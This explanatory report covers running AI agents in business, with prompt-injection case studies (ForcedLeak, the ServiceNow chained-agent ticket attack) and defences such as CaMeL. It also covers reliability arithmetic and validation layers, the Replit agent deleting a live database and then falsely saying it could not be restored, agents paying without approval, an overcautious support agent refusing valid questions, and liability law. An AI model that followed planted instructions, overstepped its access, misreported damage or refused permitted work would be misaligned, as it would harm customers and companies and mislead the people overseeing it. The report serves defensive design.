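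Databases once had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and poorly written programs passed them to the database, which ran them. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database always treats the text as data. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) gives an older example from the telephone network, which once carried control signals on the same line as voices. People could whistle commands into the phone until engineers moved the signals to a separate channel.

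A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the representative's request, the refund policy and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It has no separate channel for instructions, and it repeatedly predicts the next token. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that the model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions. The article gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. If a candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, the model may comply.

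Developers can put markers around outside text, or train a model to give its operator's instructions priority. Both make attacks harder, but the markers are just more tokens, and training only makes an unwanted response less likely. David C therefore calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's confused deputy, and doubts that anyone will ever fully fix the problem.

*Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a competition in which participants made 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to follow planted instructions. Every model followed some of them, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. At the lowest rate, an attacker who sends 200 different emails can expect about one to work.

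An attacker may be able to mislead an agent with false data alone, without planting an instruction. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats malicious data as a separate method of attack and gives false financial details as one example. An invoice that lists a fraudster's account number contains no command that the model could reject. The terminology is not yet settled, and NIST (2026) is taking comments until 18 December on a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents.

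### ForcedLeak and the ServiceNow demonstration

ForcedLeak, the 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, began with a public form that companies use to collect enquiries from potential customers. Researchers at Noma Security submitted instructions through the form, and Salesforce's software stored them as ordinary customer data. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent read the hidden instructions along with the employee's question. The instructions could make the agent collect customer records and send them out.

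An attacker would also have needed a way to send the data out. Salesforce limited the web addresses that the software could contact, but its list included a domain whose registration had expired, so an attacker could have bought it cheaply. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Salesforce took back the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, it had done so by 8 September, more than two weeks before the flaw became public.

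Those fixes blocked the route by which data could leave, but the model still could not tell an enquiry from an instruction. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) summarises a later finding by another firm, Capsule Security, that public forms could again lead agents to leak data, in both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

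In the ServiceNow demonstration, the attack started inside the company. Aaron Costello, then at the security firm AppOmni, created a user account with few permissions and used it to file a support ticket containing instructions. An administrator later asked a fairly harmless agent to process the ticket. The agent followed the instructions and called a more powerful agent, which copied a confidential ticket into the original one, where the account that filed it could read it. The attack worked even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

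This worked because the agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who started the task, not those of the user who wrote the ticket. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the default settings allowed this, so it "isn't a bug in the AI". ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring agents, advises companies to require approval for powerful tools and to keep agents with different jobs in separate teams.

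David C recommends reducing a model's permissions to those of the person whose text it is processing. This would have stopped the attack because, after reading the ticket, the agents could have opened only what its author could open. The rule is harder to apply at the retailer because customers may ask for refunds but may not issue them, so an agent that reads a customer's email could no longer issue one either. The retailer needs a way for the agent to consider the email when deciding on a refund without letting the customer control the payment.

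### Trust labels and CaMeL

Information-flow control provides one. Software labels each piece of information when it arrives and carries the label through every later step. Systems that Zhou and Zhang review track how far the company trusts the information and who may see it. For trust, the usual rule is that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input:

trust(result) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₙ))

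If order records have a trust level of 1 and customers' emails have a level of 0, a summary that uses both has a level of 0. The retailer can bar level-0 information from determining the amount of a refund or the account that receives it. Both would have to come from the order record. Some customers change banks, so these systems also allow endorsement, in which an authorised person or check raises the information's trust level. For example, a representative might phone the customer on the number already on file to confirm the new account.

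Labels should also show what each source has the right to decide. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a system that asks a source whether a confidential draft has approval for release. A yes-or-no answer has no room for a planted instruction, but a yes can still lead the system to send the draft outside the company. Similarly, a customer may write that a manager has already agreed to a $900 refund. That message gives the retailer a reason to ask the manager, but it doesn't authorize the refund.

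The best-known system built on these ideas is CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL uses two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A quarantined model extracts facts from outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, labels each value and checks the company's policies before every tool call.

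In the kettle example, the planning model would write a program that reads the email, has the quarantined model extract the order number and complaint, looks up the price and delivery date, and refunds the price if the order qualifies. If the email also contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, the agent won't send it, because the program has no such step and the quarantined model can't add one.

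The email can still affect which steps run. If the program pays when the customer reports damage, a customer who lies gets the money. CaMeL prevents the email from giving the agent a new task, but it does not detect fraud. The software that tracks labels can also miss indirect influence, for example when an untrusted value determines whether a trusted one changes.

### What the protection costs

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. They tested CaMeL on teams of agents and found that labels can disappear when one agent passes work to another, even if each agent is running CaMeL correctly. In their demonstration, one agent fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained a planted instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the details and asked a third agent to send them to a colleague. The third agent treated the whole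 message as a trusted request, so it also emailed the details to an outsider.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately between agents and preserves the labels. The researchers tested five models on 949 pairings of an ordinary task with an attack. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

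The averages combine very different results for individual models. Without protection, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against the older GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and none against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore added little protection for the strongest models on this test. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and real attackers adapt. In the competition that *Bounded Agents* cites, no model resisted every attack.

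Peters-Gill and colleagues also measured how the defences affect normal work, using a separate set of 112 tasks about industrial equipment, with no attacks. CaMeL on each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL reduced the share for those two models by less than one further point. If the retailer's agents handled 10,000 complaints a month and their completion rate fell by 14 points, its staff would have to handle another 1,400. The agents also become slower, since CaMeL's programs are longer than ordinary tool requests. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was significantly slower than simpler defences that filter or mark the text.

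Most of the tasks failed because the planning model has to commit to a program before it sees any data. If the customer's email concerns two orders and a gift card, the program may have no step for the second order. An ordinary agent would adapt, but attackers exploit that flexibility. Other defences also reduce task completion. *Bounded Agents* limits what agents can do and pass on, which lowered completion on a related test by 13.9 points in a strict mode and 8.6 in an interactive one.

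The CaMeL experiments did not include its data policies, such as a rule about which account may receive a refund. The results therefore show how well CaMeL prevents new actions, but not how well it prevents false values in permitted actions. Adding these policies would improve security but might block more legitimate work.

The retailer can limit the drawbacks of this design by choosing where to use it. Most refunds follow the same few steps, so a program written in advance should handle them well, and a complaint that doesn't fit can go to a representative. An agent that researches suppliers on the open web needs more freedom. The retailer could let it adapt as it reads, but give it no means of paying anyone or sending out confidential data.

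### How far the comparison with staff holds

Employees make both kinds of mistake. An HR adviser may work from a policy saved to a laptop in 2022, and an accounts clerk may pay a fraudster who poses as a supplier. A single policy library with clear end dates protects the adviser, and a rule that bank details come only from the supplier register protects the clerk. A company that already takes these measures for its staff has much of what its agents need.

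The comparison helps less where companies rely on experience. An adviser who attended the briefing on the new dismissal rules will from then on distrust any document that mentions a single warning. An agent may not retain last month's correction unless someone adds it to the agent's instructions or memory. A memory that collects corrections soon holds several versions of the same fact, which is the problem Murshed measured.

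Being able to answer correctly doesn't protect an agent from outdated information either. GPT-5.5 gave correct medical answers until it received an outdated document. A good adviser would notice the conflict and ask a colleague. A company can tell its agent to report such conflicts, but Ahmed and colleagues found that models sometimes identified a document as outdated and followed it anyway.

Companies train staff to spot fraud, often with fake phishing emails, and developers train models to resist planted instructions. This training is useful, but it protects an agent less well than it protects a workforce, because all copies of an agent share the same weaknesses and an attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds. Blocking the path from outside text to the payment system works however persuasive the text is.

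Such a block would not have helped the HR agent. The 2022 policy came from the company's own library, so it would have carried a trusted label, and the agent would have applied it unless someone in HR had entered its expiry date.

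## How can a system that varies from run to run be controlled?

Even with the right access and the current policy, the refund agent may pay a claim on one run and refuse it on the next. The retailer can remove some of this variation. To control the rest, it has to limit what the agent's output can do and estimate how often the output is wrong.

### Why the same request gives different results

A language model calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and the software that runs it draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities. Suppose a customer writes that a kettle "came a bit dented". If the model gives 55% to a token that begins an approval and 40% to one that begins a refusal, both decisions will occur over many runs. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so a single draw can change the rest of the task.

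Developers can turn off the random draw by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software always take the most likely token. The output should then be the same every time, but often it isn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

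The cause is rounding: computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. If a program starts with 10²⁰, adds 0.1 and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding discards the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ before adding 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes many customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The refund agent's decision can therefore depend slightly on how busy the supplier's servers are. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that such effects hardly matter for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but matter a good deal for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. Borderline claims like the dented kettle are therefore probably more affected than clear ones.

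Engineers can remove this cause of variation. When Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were identical. On a smaller model, the change increased the time for one set of requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same method to SGLang, an open-source program for running models. A company that rents its model depends on what the supplier offers. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may produce slightly different outputs over time, and provides a code that helps them notice when its system has changed.

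Repeatable output would help the retailer investigate a bad refund, because engineers could reproduce it exactly. But the output would repeat only when the input is the same, and customers describe the same problem in different words. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that most coped well with tool failures and altered data formats, but many did worse after a rewording that kept an instruction's meaning.

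An agent's choices during a task also vary between runs. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions to a working system that answers queries about product documentation. They asked each question ten times with the same model, documents and settings. A model compared pairs of answers to the same question and classified roughly a quarter as different in meaning. In 44% of those differing pairs, the runs first diverged in how the agent searched, including 20% where they first diverged in the number of searches launched in the first round. Only 18% first diverged at the writing stage. Ordinary code could set a fixed number of searches, though Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested whether this helps.

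Model updates can change all of this behaviour at once. One team interviewed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) kept old models running beside new ones because upgrades could break its agents' workflows.

### Variation and error

Some variation is harmless, such as different wording in the agent's confirmation emails. But if the agent pays a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday, at least one decision is probably wrong. Gupta and colleagues found 185 pairs of answers that directly contradicted each other even though both runs had followed the same search steps.

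An agent can also make the same error every time. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four recent models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. In a task that required dividing $40,000 among partners, Gemini 4 Argon got the division wrong in all eight attempts and Grok 4.7 in seven, and all fifteen failures produced identical payments. The agents had apparently left out a $275 debt owed to the partnership. Comparing repeated runs would have made the mistake look correct.

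Rabanser and colleagues therefore score consistency separately from accuracy. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency p, its consistency on that task is:

(2p − 1)²

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five. The group's results page for customer-service tasks, Princeton HAL's *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, lists one agent with 32% accuracy and a consistency of 0.69, and another with 79% accuracy and a consistency of 0.50. The more accurate agent is more useful overall, but its failures are harder to plan for. If the refund agent always fails on gift cards, the retailer can send gift-card claims to staff, but it can't do that when the failures fall on different claims each day.

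Average scores can hide this variation. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026) reports two runs of a model on the same 100 tasks at temperature zero. The success rate rose from 88% to 91%, but 15 tasks changed outcome, nine from failure to success and six from success to failure. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) draws on 60,000 attempts at coding tasks and reports that a score based on one run per task could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. If the retailer rewords its instructions and the agent's score rises by three points, it should repeat the test before attributing the gain to the new wording.

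### What small error rates add up to

If a task has n steps and each succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds with probability rⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds only about 36% of the time:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If each step of a 20-step task succeeds 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole task succeeds about 36% of the time. Each step would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time for the whole task to succeed 95% of the time. Shortening the task to ten steps, still at 95% each, raises its success rate to about 60%, and most of the deployed agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed run for no more than ten steps before a person intervenes. Real agents can do better than this calculation if they notice a failed step and retry it, so the 36% figure illustrates the risk of long tasks rather than predicting how a particular agent will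 perform.

Volume matters as much as length. Suppose the retailer grows to 10,000 refunds a day and the agent gets only 0.1% of them wrong. That is still ten wrong refunds a day. If a manager checks 100 refunds at random, the chance of missing all ten is about 90%:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The manager would have to check about 2,600 refunds a day to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten wrong ones. If the manager checked only 100 a day, it would take about a month to reach the same chance, and the agent would have made 300 wrong refunds by then.

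Testing before launch has a similar limit. Suppose the agent handles 300 independent test cases without a failure. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would have about a 5% chance of doing the same, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The retailer therefore can't confidently rule out an error rate of around 1%, which would mean 100 wrong refunds a day. To rule out anything above 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The test cases also have to differ, because the retailer would learn little about how the agent handles gift cards from 3,000 runs of the kettle complaint.

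### Repeated-trial scores

A common measure of reliability is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task on all k attempts. A related measure, pass@k, is the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts. When *ORAgentBench* (2026) gave an agent three attempts at each of its easy planning problems, the agent solved 56% of them at least once but only 22% all three times. Pass@k is useful for writing code, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep the one that works, but pass^k is more relevant to issuing refunds, because the first attempt pays out money.

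To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The share of possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded is:

C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(c, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from c. They then average this share over all the tasks. Two agents with the same 90% success rate can have very different scores. If one always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. If the other has a 90% chance on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

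τ-bench, a 2024 test based on simulated customer service, made the measure well known. According to *ReliabilityBench* (2026), it showed that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts might succeed consistently on only 25% of tasks. Bank-World applies the measure to much newer models. These are the results for its 25 tasks in which the agent receives all its instructions at the start:

| Model | Solved at least once in eight | Average success per attempt | Solved all eight times |
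|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 80% | 55% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% | 42% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 76% | 38.5% | 0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 80% | 34% | 4% |

Sol solved 32% of the tasks eight times in a row. If it had a 55% chance on every task, that figure would be below 1%, so it does some tasks dependably, and a bank could start by giving it work of that kind. Gemini solved 19 of the 25 tasks at least once but none of them every time, so a bank that saw one good demonstration could easily overrate it.

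These tasks are harder than a kettle refund because the agent must reconcile records, obtain permission and complete every necessary action. One serious mistake also reduces the score to zero. Agents can be much more consistent on narrow work. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), software fixed the order of the main steps, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 extracted all 25 facts correctly from technical datasheets in every repeat. A test of only 25 facts could easily miss a rare error, but the result suggests that the retailer would benefit from giving its agent narrow tasks with a fixed sequence.

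Waiting for better models may not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues compared models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found that reliability improved moderately on customer-service tasks and hardly at all on general research tasks, although accuracy rose much more. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models find more ways to approach a task.

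### A refund passes through a validation layer

The validation layer that Telang and colleagues recommend leaves the model free to vary but restricts which of its proposals take effect. At the retailer, the agent would have no credential for the payment system. It could only send a proposal to a checking program, giving the order number, customer, amount, destination and reason. The program would then look up the order itself, because the agent might have copied the price wrongly, and apply a fixed set of checks:

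| Check | If the proposal fails |
|---|---|
| The order belongs to this customer | Refuse |
| This refund plus any earlier ones is no more than the price paid | Refuse |
| The money goes back to the card that paid | Ask a person |
| The order arrived within the last 30 days | Ask a person |
| The amount is at most $100 | Ask a person |
| The agent's total for the day is below its cap | Pause the agent and alert its owner |

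The $80 refund for the kettle passes every check, so the program pays it and records the result. A $5,000 credit on the same order fails the price check. The proposed refund for the $300 coffee machine goes to a representative, who sees the order record and the customer's email beside the proposal.

For this to work, the program has to count related and simultaneous refunds towards one limit, as with delegated authority. It should also tell the agent why it refused a proposal, but stop the task after a few refusals. Otherwise the agent may keep changing its proposal until one version passes.

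Bain recommends similar limits on how many tools an agent may call in a row, how long it may run and how much it may spend. It also recommends switching automatically to simple rules or a person when the agent's performance falls. Companies need to test these measures, since an untested emergency stop may not work when they need it.

### What the layer cannot catch

Suppose a customer sends a moving story and a photograph of an undamaged kettle, and the agent proposes an $80 refund. The order is genuine, recent and under $100, so the refund is permitted and the program pays it without checking whether the customer deserves it.

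The retailer can turn some of this judgement into rules. For example, it might require a courier's damage report for anything over $50. But it can't do this for every claim, and stricter evidence rules will turn away some honest customers. For claims the rules don't cover, it has to check a sample of paid refunds and accept some losses. With the $100 limit, ten wrong refunds a day cost no more than $1,000.

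The layer also misses mistakes that involve no proposal. If the agent wrongly turns a customer down, the layer has nothing to check, so managers have to sample refusals as well as payments. It also has nothing to check when the agent leaves work unfinished. In Bank-World's single-turn tasks, the agents reached an acceptable main decision in 574 attempts but failed to complete the required actions in 173 of them.

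Actions that each look reasonable can also add up to a wrong result. In another Bank-World task, the agents had to credit a customer for two returns. The usual mistake was to credit $8,669.18 and $6,272.91, which already had the processing fees deducted, and then charge the fees again. This left the customer $344.20 short. To catch this, the layer would need to compare the final balance with the expected one. Such checks would be worth building for refunds, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation Rabanser and colleagues found in simulated customer service.

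A second model could check the refunds for weak reasons, but its verdicts would vary too. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) tested programs that use a model to decide whether an add-on for an agent is malicious. Their overall scores barely changed across three runs, but on one set of add-ons, one program changed its verdict on 57% of the items and another on 64%. The tests used a single, relatively cheap model, so stronger ones may do better. The retailer could still use such a checker to pick out refunds for a person to read, while ordinary code enforces the hard limits.

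A rule can also block too much. Telang and colleagues describe a support agent that refused to answer valid questions after engineers tightened the ban on naming a competitor. A team would have needed to count refused questions as well as forbidden mentions to notice this problem, since counting mentions alone would have made the tighter ban look successful. The company might have done better to keep its comparison articles out of the agent's search and send questions about the competitor to a person. The lawyers could also have decided whether they objected to every mention or only to certain claims.

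### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, a community for business-software companies, was building an app by describing it to a coding agent from the software company Replit. According to SaaStr, after nine days the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters.

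The warnings did not limit what the agent could do. At the time, Replit's apps used one database for both development and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". Replit began separating development databases from live ones to limit what the agent could reach and, in Masad's words as quoted by Tom's Hardware, "to prevent this categorically". It also added a mode in which users can plan with the agent without letting it change anything, though SaaStr doubts that this enforces a code freeze.

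Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. Publishing the app can still delete a column from the live database if the agent has deleted that column from the development database. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves them without reading could still lose data.

Bank-World gives some idea of how often agents break instructions. In nine of its tasks, the agent had to wait for approval before making a payment, and nothing in the simulated bank stopped it from paying early. Gemini broke the approval rules in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, Sol in 13 of 63 and Opus in 11 of 61. Most of these payments had no approval, and the rest were for the wrong amount. A program that compared each payment with the approval record would have blocked all 41.

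Grok never broke the rules in 67 attempts, so instructions clearly work better with some models than others. But by the same arithmetic as for the 300 tests, its true violation rate could still be about 4%. Bain points out that a rule built into the platform applies to every agent every time, unlike a policy document, which someone has to remember to check.

Companies still give agents access they don't need. In October 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) described reports that an agent had erased the final cut of a Swedish reality series. The agent had access to the production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The same month, OpenAI reported that some of its own agents had mistaken routine instructions for permission they had not been given.

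### Variable staff and variable agents

Companies already manage variation among human representatives, who may refuse one claim and later pay a similar one, or read the same policy differently from a colleague. They set spending limits, check samples of work and review unusual cases. These methods also work for agents.

The comparison becomes less reliable when errors are correlated. Suppose a new refund rule is slightly ambiguous, and each of 20 representatives has a 5% chance of misreading it. On average, one of them will, and about 5% of refunds under the rule will be wrong. If 20 copies of one agent do the work instead, there may be a 5% chance that all of them misread the rule. The expected number of wrong refunds is the same, but the retailer faces a small chance of getting every refund under the rule wrong. People's errors can be correlated too, for instance when a manager explains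 the rule badly to the whole team, but representatives have different experience and may question the explanation.

Using models from several suppliers only partly reduces this risk. All four models in Bank-World, each from a different company, charged the customer twice for the same fees. Together, they made this error in 27 of 32 attempts. A retailer that had one of them check another's work might well have missed it.

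Every copy of an agent can also change overnight when the supplier updates the model, whereas retraining a team of staff takes weeks, during which managers can monitor progress. After an update, the results of the 3,000 tests describe a model that the retailer no longer uses.

Sampling catches this kind of failure more reliably than it catches rare, scattered errors. If an update makes 10% of refunds wrong, a random check of 100 will almost certainly find some, since the chance of finding none is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or less than one in 30,000. But if the manager checks at the end of the day, the agent will already have made about 1,000 wrong payments.

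The retailer can reduce that number by giving the new model only 5% of the refunds on its first day. The same fault would then cause about 50 wrong payments, and a check of 100 of the new model's refunds would still almost certainly reveal it. The retailer should also rerun its test cases on both models and compare the results case by case, because the average score can stay the same even if the new model fails cases that the old one passed. If the new model does worse, the retailer can return to the old one, provided the supplier still offers it.

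## Who answers when an agent causes harm?

Suppose a model update gets past the retailer's checks, and the agent tells several customers that their cracked kettles are safe to use. One customer is scalded. A court may have to decide whether the retailer is liable. The retailer has to decide which of its people must explain the mistake and put it right. Somebody also has to establish what the agent read, was told and did. A company can do well on one of these and badly on another; it may, for example, keep excellent logs but have nobody whose job is to act on them.

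### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Discussions of liability usually start with *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot there told Moffatt that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that barred claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied within a week. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay the difference.

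Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", a much-quoted phrase that is his and not the airline's. He called the argument remarkable and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

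The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Air Canada replied that the correct rule was on another page of its website. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of the site to trust, and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

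Business Law Today notes that this is not a court decision, and other judges do not have to follow it. The airline also did not say what kind of chatbot it was using, so a company with a well-tested agent can't tell from the decision how much testing would count as reasonable care.

### Why liability for staff does not carry over neatly

If an employee had given Moffatt the same wrong answer by phone, Moffatt would have had a simpler claim under vicarious liability. This rule makes an employer liable for a legal wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer trained and supervised that employee well. An AI agent can't commit a legal wrong, because it is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty of care. The claimant therefore has to find fault elsewhere, usually in how the company chose, tested or supervised the agent.

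This can leave a customer worse off when bad advice comes from an AI agent instead of a human representative. If a representative carelessly says that a cracked kettle is safe, the retailer is liable for the burn, however well it trained them. If an agent says the same thing, the retailer may reply that it ran 3,000 tests, checked samples every week and could not reasonably have done more. A judge might accept that, or might decide that the retailer, having measured the agent's error rate, knew some customers would get dangerous advice. Customers who are only owed a refund avoid this problem because they can claim it under the contract, whether a person or an agent refused it.

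Employers can sometimes avoid vicarious liability by showing that an employee was pursuing personal goals outside the job. An agent has no such goals, so a company that says its agent acted on its own is describing a fault in a system it chose to deploy.

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the other elements of the claim, and defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that the AI did not cause it, or that someone else shares the fault.

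The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective software can therefore claim against its maker without proving that the maker was careless. The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not have helped Moffatt.

The EU AI Act instead sets out what companies must do before anything goes wrong. Companies that use a high-risk system must follow the supplier's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and monitor how the system performs. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months, tell workers before using the system on them, and report serious incidents. Software that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, while a refund agent probably does not. The Act originally set these duties to start in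 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, so companies need to check which date applies.

### When the supplier may be liable

In Mobley v. Workday, job applicants allege that screening tools from the HR-software company Workday disproportionately rejected people based on race, age and disability. In June 2026 a federal court in California denied most of Workday's request to dismiss parts of the case, a ruling lawyers discuss on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday had argued that it could not be liable under California's employment law if the employers using its tools were not. The court said that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable for its own discriminatory conduct.

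The court used "agent" in its older legal sense, a person or company that acts for another, to describe Workday, not its software. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the court had accepted this theory earlier in the case partly to avoid loopholes in liability. Such a loophole might open if an employer could say the vendor's tool made the decision and the vendor could say it only sold software.

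The court is still a long way from deciding whether the tools discriminated. In 2025 it gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which allowed Mobley to notify similar applicants and invite them to join, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. HR Dive reports that Workday has argued that the federal age-discrimination law does not let job applicants bring this type of claim. Another order, in March 2026, attracted a good deal of commentary, but Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, summed up its effect as "not much, carry on".

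A supplier's possible liability does not release an employer from its own. The Duane Morris lawyers advise employers to review the audit rights, warranties and indemnities in their vendor contracts. An indemnity might require the supplier to repay the retailer what a burned customer wins, but the customer can still sue the retailer.

### The procurement agent and the Slack channel

A judgment against a company does not determine who inside it must act. Consider the procurement agent that posted confidential contract terms to a Slack channel because it treated "share transparently" as permission. Suppose the head of purchasing had asked for a summary of supplier performance. The channel has 140 members, some of them contractors, and the post mentions a 12% discount that one supplier gives on the condition that it stays secret. The supplier complains the next day.

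Several people contributed to this. Someone wrote a vague standing instruction, and an engineer let the agent read contracts and post messages with no check in between. Whoever filed the contract may not have marked it confidential. The head of purchasing made the request and may have assumed someone else had taken care of the rest. Each of them can reasonably wait for one of the others to respond.

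This is why Telang and colleagues want a clear internal owner, who may not be the person most at fault. The owner's job is to pause the agent, have the post removed, make sure the supplier gets an explanation, and see that the cause is fixed. To do this, the owner needs the power to switch the agent off and to make other departments change their settings. It also helps if colleagues don't simply blame the agent, though the accountability wedge described by Wiles and colleagues makes them more likely to do so.

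### What the audit trail must hold

The owner first has to find out what happened. The data sources, prompts and tool calls that Telang and colleagues want companies to record would explain part of it, but the Slack post needs somewhat more. The entries on the right are invented:

| What to record | What it shows about the Slack post |
|---|---|
| The request, its author and the time | The head of purchasing asked about performance, not prices |
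| The standing instructions in force | They included "share transparently" |
| Every document the agent received, with its version and any confidentiality label | The agent received the whole contract, which had a "confidential" label |
| The model's version and settings | The supplier had updated the model two days earlier |
| Each tool request and its response | The agent searched the contract library, then posted to the channel |
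| The identity and permissions used | The agent's own login, which could post to any channel |
| Checks and approvals | No program checked the post and nobody approved it |
| The result and what followed | The exact text, the channel's members at the time, and when someone deleted it |

These entries help the owner decide what to fix. The contract had a label, so whoever filed it did nothing wrong, and the engineer should add a check that stops labelled documents from reaching a shared channel. If the label had been missing, that check would not have stopped the post, and the company would need to review how it files contracts. The list of members shows whether the discount reached anyone outside the company, which the supplier will want to know.

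The agent must not be able to edit this record, and Slack's own log of the post is a useful way to check the record's accuracy. The record also needs protection from people, since it contains a second copy of the secret discount. The company might let only the owner and a few investigators read the full text, and might delete the text after a set period. Six months may be too short, because a contract dispute can begin much later.

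A company can lose a case because it lacks evidence. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada's defence based on its tariff failed because it did not produce the terms it relied on. It also produced no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, and Rivers inferred that this evidence would not have helped the airline. A company that cannot show what its agent told a customer may be unable to rebut the customer's screenshot.

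### Why the agent's explanation is not proof

The owner could also ask the procurement agent why it shared the discount. The agent might reply that it took "share transparently" to cover contract terms. That may be right, but the agent might give an equally fluent explanation if the real cause were something else, such as the model update.

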